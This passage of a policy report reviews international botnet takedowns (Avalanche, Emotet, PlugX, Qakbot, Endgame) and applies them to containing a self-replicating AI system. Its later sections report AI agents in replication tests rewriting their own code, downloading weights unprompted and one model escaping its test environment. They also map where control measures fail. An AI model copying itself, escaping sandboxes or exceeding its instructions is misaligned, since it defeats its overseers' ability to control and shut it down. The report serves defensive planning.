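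For the domain names, the partners used court orders where they could get them and asked registries to cooperate voluntarily elsewhere. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) puts the first year's total at 832,000 names in 57 jurisdictions. Registries could transfer names to the Registrar of Last Resort, a nonprofit that Shadowserver had set up to take over abused domains. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border legal problems of the internet, explains that whether a registry needs an order usually depends on its national law, its own policies and the action requested. Reserving an unused name and redirecting traffic to a sinkhole, for example, may require different procedures.

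Official counts of the participating countries differ, apparently because they cover different things. The Verden prosecutors thank the American authorities and those of 39 other states for their help with the investigation. Adding Germany gives 41, which fits the "more than 40" in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* (2016). INTERPOL's figure of 30 refers to the action day. Eurojust's 29 may leave out Germany because it was the country being helped, but Eurojust does not say so.

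| What the figure covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with victims | More than 180 | INTERPOL |
| Jurisdictions with affected domain names | 57 | Shadowserver Foundation |
| Countries cooperating in the investigation | 41, including Germany | Staatsanwaltschaft Verden |
| Countries involved in the action day | 30 or 29 | INTERPOL; Eurojust |
| Countries with searches, arrests or seizures of servers and domain names | 10 | Staatsanwaltschaft Verden |
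| Countries with arrests and searches | 5 | US Department of Justice |

The last row is also uncertain, because four days later the US Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources from the December 5, 2016 Announcement* (2016) gave the number as four. In any case, police entered buildings in only a few countries, and most of the others helped in less visible ways.

### Renewing the blocks

As with Conficker, the infected computers kept generating domain names, and the partners had blocked only about a year's worth. In late 2017, Europol reported that 55% of the originally infected computers were still infected, according to PortSwigger's *1,500 malicious domains sinkholed and one suspect arrested in Belarus*. This 45% decline was somewhat faster than Conficker's 37% a year in the median country, though the two measurements may not be comparable. The partners renewed the blocks and also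 blocked the domain names of Andromeda, another large botnet.

In 2018 the partners again took control of domain names, this time 854,000 under 78 top-level domains. They could not get court orders in Germany for this round, so they relied on American orders, letters of support from the German prosecutor and the registries' voluntary cooperation. Le Pochat and colleagues report that the 2019 round covered the next five years, with almost two million names. This brought the total to more than 4.3 million.

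In the 2017 round, the partners could not acquire one Andromeda domain ending in .ru, which was off the market. It came back on sale in August 2018, and Shadowserver bought it. Infected machines then tried to connect to it from more than two million additional addresses. If a criminal had bought the domain first, those machines might have come under criminal control again. Shadowserver lost the domain for a time that autumn because somebody in Russia mistakenly reported it for abuse.

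### The suspected leader

When police came to arrest the suspected leader, Gennady Kapkanov, at his apartment in Poltava, Ukraine, he allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through the front door and tried to escape from a fourth-floor balcony. They arrested him, but a local court released him within days, and he promptly disappeared. Krebs on Security reports that the judge said prosecutors had failed to file the proper charges, including any for shooting at the officers. Kyiv Post's *Poltava court releases cyber-criminal suspect* says that prosecutors had not justified keeping him in custody.

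Ukrainian police caught Kapkanov again in Kyiv in February 2018. He had been using a false passport. A court ordered him held for 60 days, Interfax-Ukraine reported. By May 2019 he was facing prosecution in Ukraine for hosting GozNym, one of the banking programs on Avalanche, according to *GozNym Malware Cybercriminal Network Dismantled in International Operation* (2019).

Dozens of countries had prepared for more than four years, but this did not prevent a failure in one local courtroom. Germany could not have taken over every prosecution, because it had no extradition agreement with some of the suspects' countries. But Avalanche does not seem to have returned during Kapkanov's 15 months at large. Shadowserver wrote in December 2018 that the blocks had kept criminals away from the infected machines throughout. This is some evidence that arrests do not matter more than infrastructure, at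 least where defenders can keep control of the domain names.

### If there were only days

Nobody could spend four years preparing to stop an AI system whose copies doubled every few days. Some of the work done on Avalanche would be unnecessary, though. The partners delayed the action by about a year to identify suspects, and a self-directed AI system might have no operator to find. Requests to domain registries can also go much faster. The Conficker volunteers approached the registries for about 110 domain endings in less than three weeks, though they were far less concerned about secrecy and did not try to coordinate arrests.

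Sorting the domain names could be quicker too. Le Pochat and colleagues trained a model on the prosecutors' earlier decisions. Its most useful input was the length of each name's registration, since criminals usually paid for short periods. People still judged the doubtful cases, but in 2019 the model reduced their work by 76.9%. In tests on earlier rounds, the model and human reviewers together were right 97.6% of the time. At that rate, they would misjudge about 140 of the roughly 6,000 names that needed a decision in 2019. That might be acceptable in an emergency if owners could get their names back quickly.

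It is less clear whether secrecy would be worth the time it takes. A simple worm does not react to public warnings, so defenders could warn everyone at once. An AI system that could read the news and change its methods might respond to a warning much as Avalanche's administrators would have.

A late country would still cause trouble, but how soon would depend on how fast the copies multiply. Suppose the authorities shut down 99% of the copies on one day, and the remaining 1% are in a country that is not ready. The survivors need between six and seven doublings to restore the original number. If they double every five days, as in the earlier example, the late country has about 33 days to act before that happens. If they double every 12 hours, it has a little over three days. Both are longer than the 24 hours that Avalanche's administrators needed to replace their servers. Delaying the first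 action would do more harm, because at five days per doubling, three weeks of preparation would mean about 18 times as many copies to remove.

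## Taking over Emotet's servers and cleaning infected machines abroad

Domain registries had been central to the work against Conficker and Avalanche, but they could do little about Emotet. Its infected machines contacted the control servers by numeric address, not domain name, and the addresses kept changing. In the talk *Gefangen im Netz?*, Bertram (2022), a prosecutor at the Frankfurt office that ran the German case, lists this among the legal difficulties. To redirect the traffic, police had to get into the servers.

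### Into the upper tiers

The German case began with a server in Brazil that supplied infected machines with more malicious software. Anyone could read its log files, and they led investigators to a machine in Germany. Monitoring that machine produced nothing useful, according to Bertram. But Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, found better leads by analyzing the malicious program, and investigators went on to monitor many other servers.

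Emotet's operators, like Avalanche's, had arranged their servers in tiers, so losing a few of the lowest servers would have done them little harm. The upper tiers mattered more because they sent out the updates. The Dutch police told WeLiveSecurity (2021) that two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands.

The Frankfurt prosecutors drafted letters of request with colleagues in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, so that each fitted local law, and sent them to those countries. The Dutch could do the most, because a recent law allowed their police to hack into computers. On 26 January 2021, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Lithuania, the United States, Britain, France and Canada acted together. They took about 700 servers offline, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. In Ukraine, police searched the premises of one suspect and two witnesses.

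Sources differ on who replaced Emotet's program on the main servers with the police file that cut infected machines off from the operators. WeLiveSecurity describes an update from Dutch-run servers, while other reports credit Germany's BKA. Both may be right, since the BKA could have supplied the file and the Dutch the servers.

### An update set for 25 April

Hasherezade and Segura, of the security company Malwarebytes, found that the police file behaved much like Emotet until a set date. On a newly infected machine, it copied itself into a folder under a random name, set itself to start automatically and contacted a control server, which now belonged to the police. After the set date, it deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that kept Emotet running, then shut down.

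The removal ran on Sunday, 25 April 2021, at 1 p.m. by each machine's clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Early reports misread the date as 25 March because the code counted months from zero, which made April month 3.

Police left a disarmed Emotet on people's computers for 89 days. When SearchSecurity asked why, the BKA pointed to an earlier statement that it needed to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and let owners clean them fully. Hasherezade and Segura suggest that system administrators needed time to look for other infections. During those weeks, national response teams passed the addresses of infected machines to internet providers.

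The number of machines the update reached is unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. Bertram says just over 50,000 systems were redirected to the police servers. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice from an American security centre for water companies, put the number awaiting removal at roughly one million. Bertram's figure is probably the best guide, because those machines contacted the police servers. Many of the 1.6 million may have been cleaned or replaced by then, and some may have been counted more than once as their addresses changed.

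The removal stopped Emotet from starting but left other files in place. The BKA had published a detection rule on 16 April to help administrators find these files.

### When may police change a computer in another country?

If the German police wanted to remove Emotet from a Portuguese dentist's reception computer, they would need authority under German law and a reason why doing so would not violate Portugal's sovereignty.

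Altering data on someone else's computer without authority is a crime in Germany. The Frankfurt prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a "hybrid" court order, which combined seizure with the use of technical means and extended to systems discovered later. They also relied on an ancillary power, which the law implies because police need it to exercise an express power. The BKA publicly justified the operation as a way to secure evidence.

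The need to secure evidence explains why police redirected the traffic, but it is a weak reason for removing the program, since deleting a registry entry secures no evidence. *Emotet-Takedown*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the measures needed a legal review. The BKA may have had no better argument. The BDK, a German detectives' union, maintains that the BKA cannot have its own powers to avert cyberattacks without a specific basis in the constitution.

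The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill the German government sent to parliament in June 2026, would expressly allow federal police to read, delete or change attack data on a computer without its owner's knowledge, even if this unavoidably affected third parties. The part covering the Bundespolizei, which mainly guards borders and railways, requires officers to limit changes to attack data and to reverse them afterwards where possible. Officers could enter a private computer in a way that could reveal personal data only if there was an urgent danger and a court had ordered it. In an emergency a senior officer could give the order, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days.

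The application would also have to identify the device or connection concerned, which is easy for one server but awkward for 50,000 home computers whose addresses may change overnight.

The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, backed the bill's aim in a paper published by the Bundestag, noting that France and the Netherlands already have similar powers or are preparing them. An earlier draft drew criticism. Verfassungsblog's *Das BKA als Cyberabwehrbehörde* (2026) predicted deep intrusion and little gain in security, and the think tank interface objected that several agencies would receive overlapping powers.

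None of this would bind Portugal. Under international law, police generally may not use their powers in another state without its consent or a treaty that allows it. The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, lets police obtain data stored abroad if someone entitled to disclose it agrees, but it does not give them a right to delete anything.

Police put the Emotet update on a server so that computers in many countries would download and run it. One defence is that they never entered the dentist's computer, because they only changed a file on a server in a country that had agreed, and the computer fetched it. The American affidavit specifies that "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" replaced the file, which Hasherezade and Segura cite when discussing the legal risks of sending code through a botnet. But a criminal who planted malware in an update could hardly argue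 that the victims had downloaded it themselves. The server's location helps to show who had authority over the server, but it does not settle who had authority over the dentist's computer.

A stronger defence is that removing a criminal's program does Portugal no wrong. This depends on what sovereignty protects, and governments disagree. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law had no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The update was probably lawful on that view. France's armed forces ministry took nearly the opposite position in September 2019, writing that a foreign state breached French sovereignty if it used digital means to produce effects on French territory. Both governments had hostile operations in mind, so neither statement applies straightforwardly to police work. No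 government seems to have protested publicly about the Emotet removal, but many may not have known that it included machines on their territory. According to WaterISAC, it was uncertain whether even American machines were included.

Police also risk damaging the computers they clean. They cannot know whether an infected computer runs a hospital scanner or a factory line, and they cannot test their file on every combination of hardware and software. They usually reply that they change very little. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the action touched only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' information. Leaving the machines alone was also unsafe, because they were already accepting updates from criminals.

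*Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful case. In 2022, American authorities removed Cyclops Blink, a botnet linked to Russian intelligence, from the infected devices that served as its control servers. They had a court order, worked with the manufacturers and tested the commands in advance. Clearing the control servers cut the attackers off from the other infected devices, so the authorities did not need to touch those.

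Hasherezade and Segura found a mistake even in the very simple Emotet routine. The routine tried to move the Emotet file to a temporary folder and failed. The mistake was harmless, but a similar one in a more ambitious program might not have been.

### Asking other countries first

French police had cleaned computers abroad before the Emotet operation. Retadup was a worm that mainly mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers, most of them in Latin America. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast noticed that whoever ran the worm's control server could make it delete itself without running any new code on the victims' machines. Much of the control network was in France, so Avast contacted the Gendarmerie. In July 2019 the Gendarmerie replaced the server with one that sent the reply that made the worm delete itself, and the FBI dealt with the part of the network in the United States.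 Avast counted more than 850,000 cleaned machines. Neither the French nor Avast announced any request to the Latin American governments for permission.

The removal of PlugX, a spying program associated with Chinese state-backed hackers, went quite differently. One version spread by itself on USB drives, and by 2023 its operators had abandoned the only IP address it contacted. The French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7, and soon between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses a day were connecting to its server. Over six months, connections came from more than 170 countries.

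PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have sent that command to every machine that connected. In April 2024, it instead offered the choice to national authorities under the name "sovereign disinfection". A country could ask for the list of infected addresses on its territory and then decide whether to have the machines cleaned. It could have PlugX removed from the computer alone or from any USB drive plugged into it as well. Cleaning the drives was more intrusive and carried a greater risk of damaging the owner's files. French prosecutors opened the cleaning operation in July 2024, and Europol helped bring in other countries.

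Sekoia later reported that 34 countries had asked for the data and 22 had shown interest in cleaning infected machines, but only ten carried it out. The removal command was sent to 5,539 IP addresses in those ten countries. The FBI ran a separate American operation with French help and, under a series of U.S. warrants, removed PlugX from 4,258 computers in the United States by January 2025.

| Operation | Who sent the removal | Scale | Other countries' permission |
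|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup, 2019 | French Gendarmerie | More than 850,000 machines | None announced, though the FBI helped |
| Emotet, 2021 | German and Dutch police | Probably about 50,000 machines | From partners for the servers; none announced for infected machines elsewhere |
| Qakbot, 2023 | FBI | More than 700,000 infected machines, not all cleaned | Seven countries took part; none announced for the rest |
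| PlugX, 2024–2025 | Sekoia with French authorities; FBI in the United States | 5,539 addresses and 4,258 American computers | Each country decided |

The United States had changed its approach by the time it acted against Qakbot, another program that criminals used to install ransomware. In 2021 the FBI had been careful to leave the file swap to foreign police. In 2023 it redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and instructed infected computers, in the United States and elsewhere, to download a file that removed the program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes this as part of an operation by seven countries, but the infected machines were in many more.

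The PlugX cleanup is the best precedent for respecting other countries' authority, but it also shows that doing so can make a cleanup slow and incomplete. Most governments never gave permission, including some that had asked for the data, and the cleaning began about three months after Sekoia's public offer. Those drawbacks were tolerable for an abandoned program. But an AI system whose copies doubled every five days would double 18 times in three months, producing about 260,000 copies for every one at the start. A government facing that growth would be tempted to clean machines abroad before asking permission, as the French apparently did with Retadup.

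### How Emotet came back

On 14 November 2021, about nine and a half months after the takeover, researchers at the German security company G DATA noticed that machines infected with TrickBot were downloading Emotet. In earlier years, Emotet had often installed TrickBot for paying customers. Spam emails with infected attachments followed within a day or so of the discovery.

The operators set up new control servers and gave the program new encryption keys, so the servers that police had captured were useless against the new version. The April update did not help either, because it had removed Emotet from machines without protecting them from reinfection. Some of the machines that received the new version may have been earlier victims that still carried the TrickBot malware Emotet had installed, although nobody seems to have measured this.

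By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries since Emotet's return. That was about 8% of the 1.6 million in the American affidavit, though the two counts covered different periods and probably used different methods. The new botnet could still cause serious trouble, but it had not regained its old size.

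Emotet's activity came in bursts, with long gaps between them, and the security company ESET reported in 2023 that it had gone quiet that April. ESET partly credited Microsoft, which in 2022 began blocking macros, the hidden code that Emotet's Word documents relied on, in Office files downloaded from the internet. The operators tried other kinds of attachment with less success. This suggests that a change to one widely used product may have done as much lasting damage to Emotet as the operation by eight countries, though ESET's account does not prove it.

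### Operation Endgame and the case for repeating takedowns

Police now plan for criminals to come back. Operation Endgame, which began with a large action in May 2024, is a continuing campaign against programs that give criminals their first access to a computer. Many customers buy that access to install ransomware or steal passwords, so one successful action can disrupt several gangs at once. Fortune (2024) reported that police arrested four people and seized more than 2,000 domain names in the first action.

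The second large round, in May 2025, targeted new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Riehle, in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists Qakbot and TrickBot among the programs involved, although the FBI had removed Qakbot from victims' computers less than two years earlier and Microsoft had acted against TrickBot in 2020. The same round hit DanaBot, which had also resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

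This time police obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). A warrant is of limited use if the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them, but it makes travel risky for them.

The campaign continued in June 2026 with action against three programs, including the password stealer StealC, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). In November, police took down another 102 StealC servers, Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Otto describes this as building on the June seizures, so some of the 102 may have been servers that police missed in June rather than replacements.

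| Round | Servers | Domain names | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Fortune |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | Riehle |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Eurojust |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | Eurojust |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | Otto |

These numbers measure police activity rather than crime prevented. A thousand rented servers may take less time to replace than one well-hidden control server. It would be more useful to know how soon each program returned and how many victims it then had, but the announcements rarely include either.

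The campaign now also includes cleaning. In June 2026 the partners dealt with 140,000 infections and 15,000 websites, according to CybersecAsia's *International cyber operation disrupts malware infrastructure linked to global cybercrime supply chains* (2026). In November they cleaned 681 websites that had been spreading the Gootloader program. The Dutch police announcement, Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), explains that the criminals had hacked ordinary WordPress sites and pushed them up the search results. Cleaning the sites stopped them from infecting new visitors, which seizing a control server would not have done.

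Authorities can also disrupt a botnet that has no central server to seize. Infected machines in the Sality botnet passed instructions directly to one another, as those in later versions of Conficker had. On 31 August 2026, American authorities led an operation with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to redirect Sality's traffic to a sinkhole. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality had controlled as many as a million machines at its peak. It is too early to know whether the operator can regain control of the machines.

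The most careful measurements of takedowns concern a related business, websites that flood any target with traffic for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures that began in December 2022, using records of attacks, visits to the seized sites and conversations among their users. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. The first wave cut the worldwide volume of such attacks by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave made little difference.

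The takedowns achieved more than a count of attacks would show, because the sites that returned lost 80 to 90% of their visitors. Some customers no longer felt safe, and some operators left the business. Takedowns may do similar damage to programs like StealC, whose sellers depend on customers trusting them to stay in business, but nobody has shown this with data as good.

Disruption has therefore lasted from about six weeks to more than nine months, and longer for Avalanche, where the partners kept renewing their control of the domain names. Police waited about 21 weeks between the two actions against StealC. If the first disruption lasted only six weeks, StealC's sellers would have worked normally for most of that time, but if it lasted nine months, as with Emotet, the second action would have come before they recovered. A security commentator quoted in CPO Magazine argued for repeated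 action because each round forces the criminals to rebuild.

Rebuilding takes criminals time and money, and some give up. A self-directed AI system would have no customers to lose and might not need anyone to rebuild it, because any surviving copies could start spreading again immediately. If 1% of the copies survived and grew back to full number in about 33 days, as in the earlier example, a second round 21 weeks later would come nearly four months after the system had recovered.

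## Finding what a spreading AI system depends on and who controls it

To stop an AI system that rebuilds itself, defenders would have to take away something its copies need. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that could pay for and run themselves, a population of such agents lasts only if new copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. Useful measures therefore slow the copying or speed up the removal.

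If copies doubled every five days, as in the earlier examples, defenders would have to remove half of them every five days, or about 13% a day, to stop the growth. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder. If defenders needed ten days to remove half the copies, the population would still double every ten days. But if cloud companies also made new machines harder to get, so that copying alone doubled the population only every ten days, the number of copies would stay level. Both measures have to work in every country, because copies left alone in one would keep doubling.

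### Cutting the control channel

Blocking Conficker's domain names, seizing Avalanche's servers and sending the Emotet update all interrupted or replaced an operator's instructions. This could still work on an AI system that a criminal directs from a control server, but it would do little to copies that choose their own next steps. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 467* that the worm Guan and colleagues built had "no single point of control" for defenders to take offline. Guan and colleagues also saw their agent change its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. They therefore put every safeguard outside the computers it ran on.

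The closest precedents are botnets without a central server. Criminals used one of these, GameOver Zeus, to steal bank passwords from between 500,000 and a million infected machines. The machines mostly passed instructions to one another, and each kept a list of others to contact. In 2014, the FBI, police in more than ten countries and security researchers put false entries into those lists, so that the machines contacted the defenders' servers instead of one another. They also took over the fallback domain names, which the machines computed 1,000 at a time each week.

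In 2014, Operation Tovar cut the operators of the GameOver Zeus botnet off from the computers they had infected, but police never arrested Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom American prosecutors charged with running it. By July, criminals were spreading a new version of the malware that didn't use the peer-to-peer network.

Other operators have used blockchains, which are public records of transactions. Many computers hold identical copies of a blockchain, so no registry or court can have an entry deleted. When machines infected with Glupteba lost their control server, they searched the Bitcoin blockchain for a transaction containing the address of a new one. Google disrupted Glupteba in December 2021, when it had about a million infected machines, but a new campaign began the following June. In late 2025, the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of Android television boxes, moved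 to a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain after defenders repeatedly took down their domain names.

Both of these botnets still had control servers that hosting firms could disconnect. Infected machines used the blockchain only to find the next server. GameOver Zeus had no such servers, but its machines all followed the same fixed rules for accepting new contacts, which researchers could study and exploit. Copies of an AI system that divided work among themselves would also need some way to communicate, and defenders might be able to insert false messages there. That could stop the copies from coordinating, but each could keep copying itself.

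A built-in off switch, like the ones in Retadup and PlugX, would be more useful. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) suggests that developers could do something similar for AI by designing models so that other computers can recognise them or limit what they do. Rohlf, a security engineer, concedes that criminals could remove such a feature or use models that never had it. The feature might still help if a model escaped by accident from a company that had installed it.

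### Denying computers, weights and money

Even a copy of the AI that needs no instructions has to run on a computer. Cloud companies can shut down a customer's machines and cancel the customer's passwords, often within minutes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government could reach a large part of the supply through them.

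A company would first have to work out which of its machines to shut down. If the AI system had opened its own account, the company could close it. If the system had broken into a hospital's account, shutting down the machines might also interrupt the hospital's work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists signs to look for, such as large file transfers and unusual use of AI chips, but notes that ordinary AI work produces them too.

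Cloud companies have no power over home computers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of computers running open AI models, notes that perhaps no one has a contract allowing them to disconnect a machine in someone's house. The owner's internet provider could do it, but many providers did little even to warn customers about the Conficker worm.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy only their instructions and files, which are small, and use a model that runs elsewhere. If that model belongs to a commercial AI company, the company can close the agent's account, and every copy that depends on it stops working. This is probably the most effective measure until open models are good enough to run such an agent, because few companies offer models that are. After that, the agent can use an open model instead.

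A spreading AI system also depends on access to its model's weights. Without anyone suggesting it, agents in some of the self-replication tests downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository run by an American company. Hugging Face and Chinese repositories could remove the files, but this would only slow the copying, since each working copy already has the weights and can pass them on. Removal also wouldn't stop the spread of a company's unpublished model, whose weights were never in a public repository.

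An AI system that rents computers has to pay for them. Rohlf describes how an agent might earn the money legally, for example through freelance programming or rewards for reporting software flaws, or extort it with ransomware. Cryptocurrency exchanges and payment firms could freeze the system's accounts if they knew which ones belonged to it. Freezing them would not affect copies on hacked computers, because the owners pay for the electricity.

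Finally, a system that breaks into computers depends on flaws in their software. Halstead and Righetti (2026) conclude in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that finding and exploiting a powerful enough flaw is the main bottleneck for a damaging worm. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most destructive worms of 2017, both relied on methods leaked from the US National Security Agency. A software maker can patch a flaw, but many owners never install the patch, as Conficker showed, and an AI system may be able to find another flaw.

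| What the copies may need | Who could cut it off | Where they are | Main weakness of this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from a server | Registries, hosting firms and police | Wherever the names and servers are | Self-directed copies do not need them |
| Large servers | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | Mostly the United States | Smaller models can run elsewhere |
| Home and office computers | Owners and internet providers | Every country | Someone has to find each machine |
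| A commercial model | The AI company that runs it | Mostly the United States and China | Open models may replace it |
| Weights to download | Model repositories | Mostly the United States and China | Existing copies can pass them on |
| Money | Exchanges, payment firms and cloud companies | Many countries | Stolen computers cost the system nothing |
| Unpatched software | Software makers and owners | Makers in a few countries, owners in all | The system may find another flaw |

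### How size limits the number of hosts

The model's size determines which of these measures matter most. Copying a model with 1 terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days from a home that can upload 20 megabits per second.

Running the model is harder than copying it. Models of this size run on accelerators, specialised chips that keep the weights in their own memory. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips, and the calculations need further memory. In practice, that means two servers with eight chips each, or one server with newer chips that have more memory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent for two of the 80-gigabyte chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so 16 would cost between $29,000 and $46,000 a month for a single copy.

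Two open models from the same tests were far smaller. The larger had about 122 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and took up 119 gigabytes. The other had 27 billion. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common on home computers, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card.

| | 27-billion-parameter model, compressed | 122-billion-parameter model | 1-terabyte model |
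|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 13.5 gigabytes | 119 gigabytes | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Copying at 1 gigabit per second | Under 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Copying from a home at 20 megabits per second | 1.5 hours | 13 hours | 4.6 days |
| Chips needed to hold the weights | One gaming card | Two with 80 gigabytes each | 13 with 80 gigabytes each |
| Likely hosts | Home computers and anything larger | Servers at companies and universities | Large servers, mostly in data centres |

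A terabyte model could therefore spread only among large servers, whose owners tend to monitor electricity and network use. The small model has many more possible hosts, but it is less capable, and compressing it may weaken it further. It ran on a data-centre chip in the tests, so they do not show that it could copy itself between gaming computers.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment in which a small model spread through a chain of copies from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the start. The researchers had provided the machines and deliberately left weaknesses in them. Outside the laboratory, the system would have to find suitable machines itself. The paper calls this the likely main bottleneck, since few servers on the public internet have the right chips.

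### How much lies outside a frontier state's reach

Most of the large servers are in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is still growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it was 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

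The US government may also have some influence over American companies' data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American operators accounted for 56% of the investment in those built for AI. If American companies also run 56% of the computing power outside both the United States and China, which is 18% of the total, their share there is about 10% of the total. The US government would then have no direct means of reaching the other 8% or the 10% in China, together a little under a fifth of the total.

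This estimate is rough because investment is not the same as computing power, the review's data end in 2024, and the review could not identify the operators behind a quarter of the AI investment. An American order to shut down machines in another country might also conflict with that country's law.

China's position is nearly the reverse. About 90% of the computing power is in other countries, and Chinese companies run very little of it. If a large model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government might need American help within hours, while an American government in the same position could do much of the work at home. Smuggled chips would add to the difficulty, because a company that has them has a good reason not to report a problem with them. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of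 2025, about a third of the country's computing power.

Even a fifth, or much less, could be plenty for a spreading AI system. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres together have a capacity equal to about 12 million H100 chips, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of about 44 million. One ten-thousandth of that would be about 4,400 chips, enough for more than 300 copies of the terabyte model if each chip had an H100's memory. Those copies could run outside the largest sites, so defenders could miss them even if they watched all of those sites closely.

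Small models run in many more places. SentinelLABS and Censys, an internet-scanning company, spent 293 days looking for computers that ran Ollama, a popular program for using open models, and that anyone could reach over the internet. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. China had a little over 30%, and The Hacker News (2026) lists the United States, Germany, France and South Korea next.

| Location | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | Publicly reachable Ollama servers |
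|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Less than China's share |
| China | About 10% | A little over 30% |
| Outside the United States | 28% | About 70% or more |
| Outside China | About 90% | Just under 70% |

So for either government, roughly 70% or more of these servers would be abroad. A large lead in AI chips makes the United States much less dependent on foreign help in containing a large model, but hardly less dependent in containing a small one.

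About 23,000 of the 175,108 servers formed a stable core and more than a third appeared only once, so the total is higher than the number online at any one time. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports a count close to that core, about 25,000 in April 2026, including 3,550 in Germany. It compares this with a count of 1,139 in September 2025, but SentinelLABS had already found far more in 2025, so most of the increase probably comes from different search methods.

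Neither count measures how many computers an AI system could capture. Someone may be able to use the model on a server without being able to install another program there, and many of the servers are too weak to run a capable model. But the counts also leave out every gaming computer that does not respond to unsolicited connections from the internet. They are more useful for identifying which countries would be involved than for estimating the number of possible hosts.

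The owners may be hard to identify, too. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and police cannot send a request to an unknown owner. Many owners might not notice an extra program, because it would not slow down anybody's work on an idle machine. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* checked a sample of such servers at different hours and found that only 8 to 12% were running a model at any one time.

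### The debate over rogue replication

How much this matters depends on whether a spreading AI system could survive outside a laboratory. In October 2024, Rohlf thought this extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because an AI system would need expensive chips, storage and money, and no model at the time could find and exploit flaws in distant computers well enough to steal these resources. Worms had also become rarer since the 2000s because companies patched faster, computers ran a wider variety of software, defenders had learned to use sinkholes, and attackers who found a good flaw preferred to use it quietly.

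A month later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that large populations of rogue AI agents were plausible, and it saw no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It reasoned that criminals already made large sums from online fraud, that AI agents might take a share and spend it on computing power, and that authorities could have trouble finding machines the agents had rented under false identities.

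Rohlf's point about hacking ability is now out of date. Anthropic's strongest public models have improved in the self-replication tests, from a 6% success rate for one released in May 2025 to 81% for one released in February 2026. These models were copying an open model's weights, not their own, and the target computers lacked ordinary defences. But an Anthropic model has also found and exploited real flaws and escaped from its test environment. Halstead and Righetti asked experts in 2025 when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the kind of attack a major worm needs. The median answer was 2031, and skilled forecasters said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

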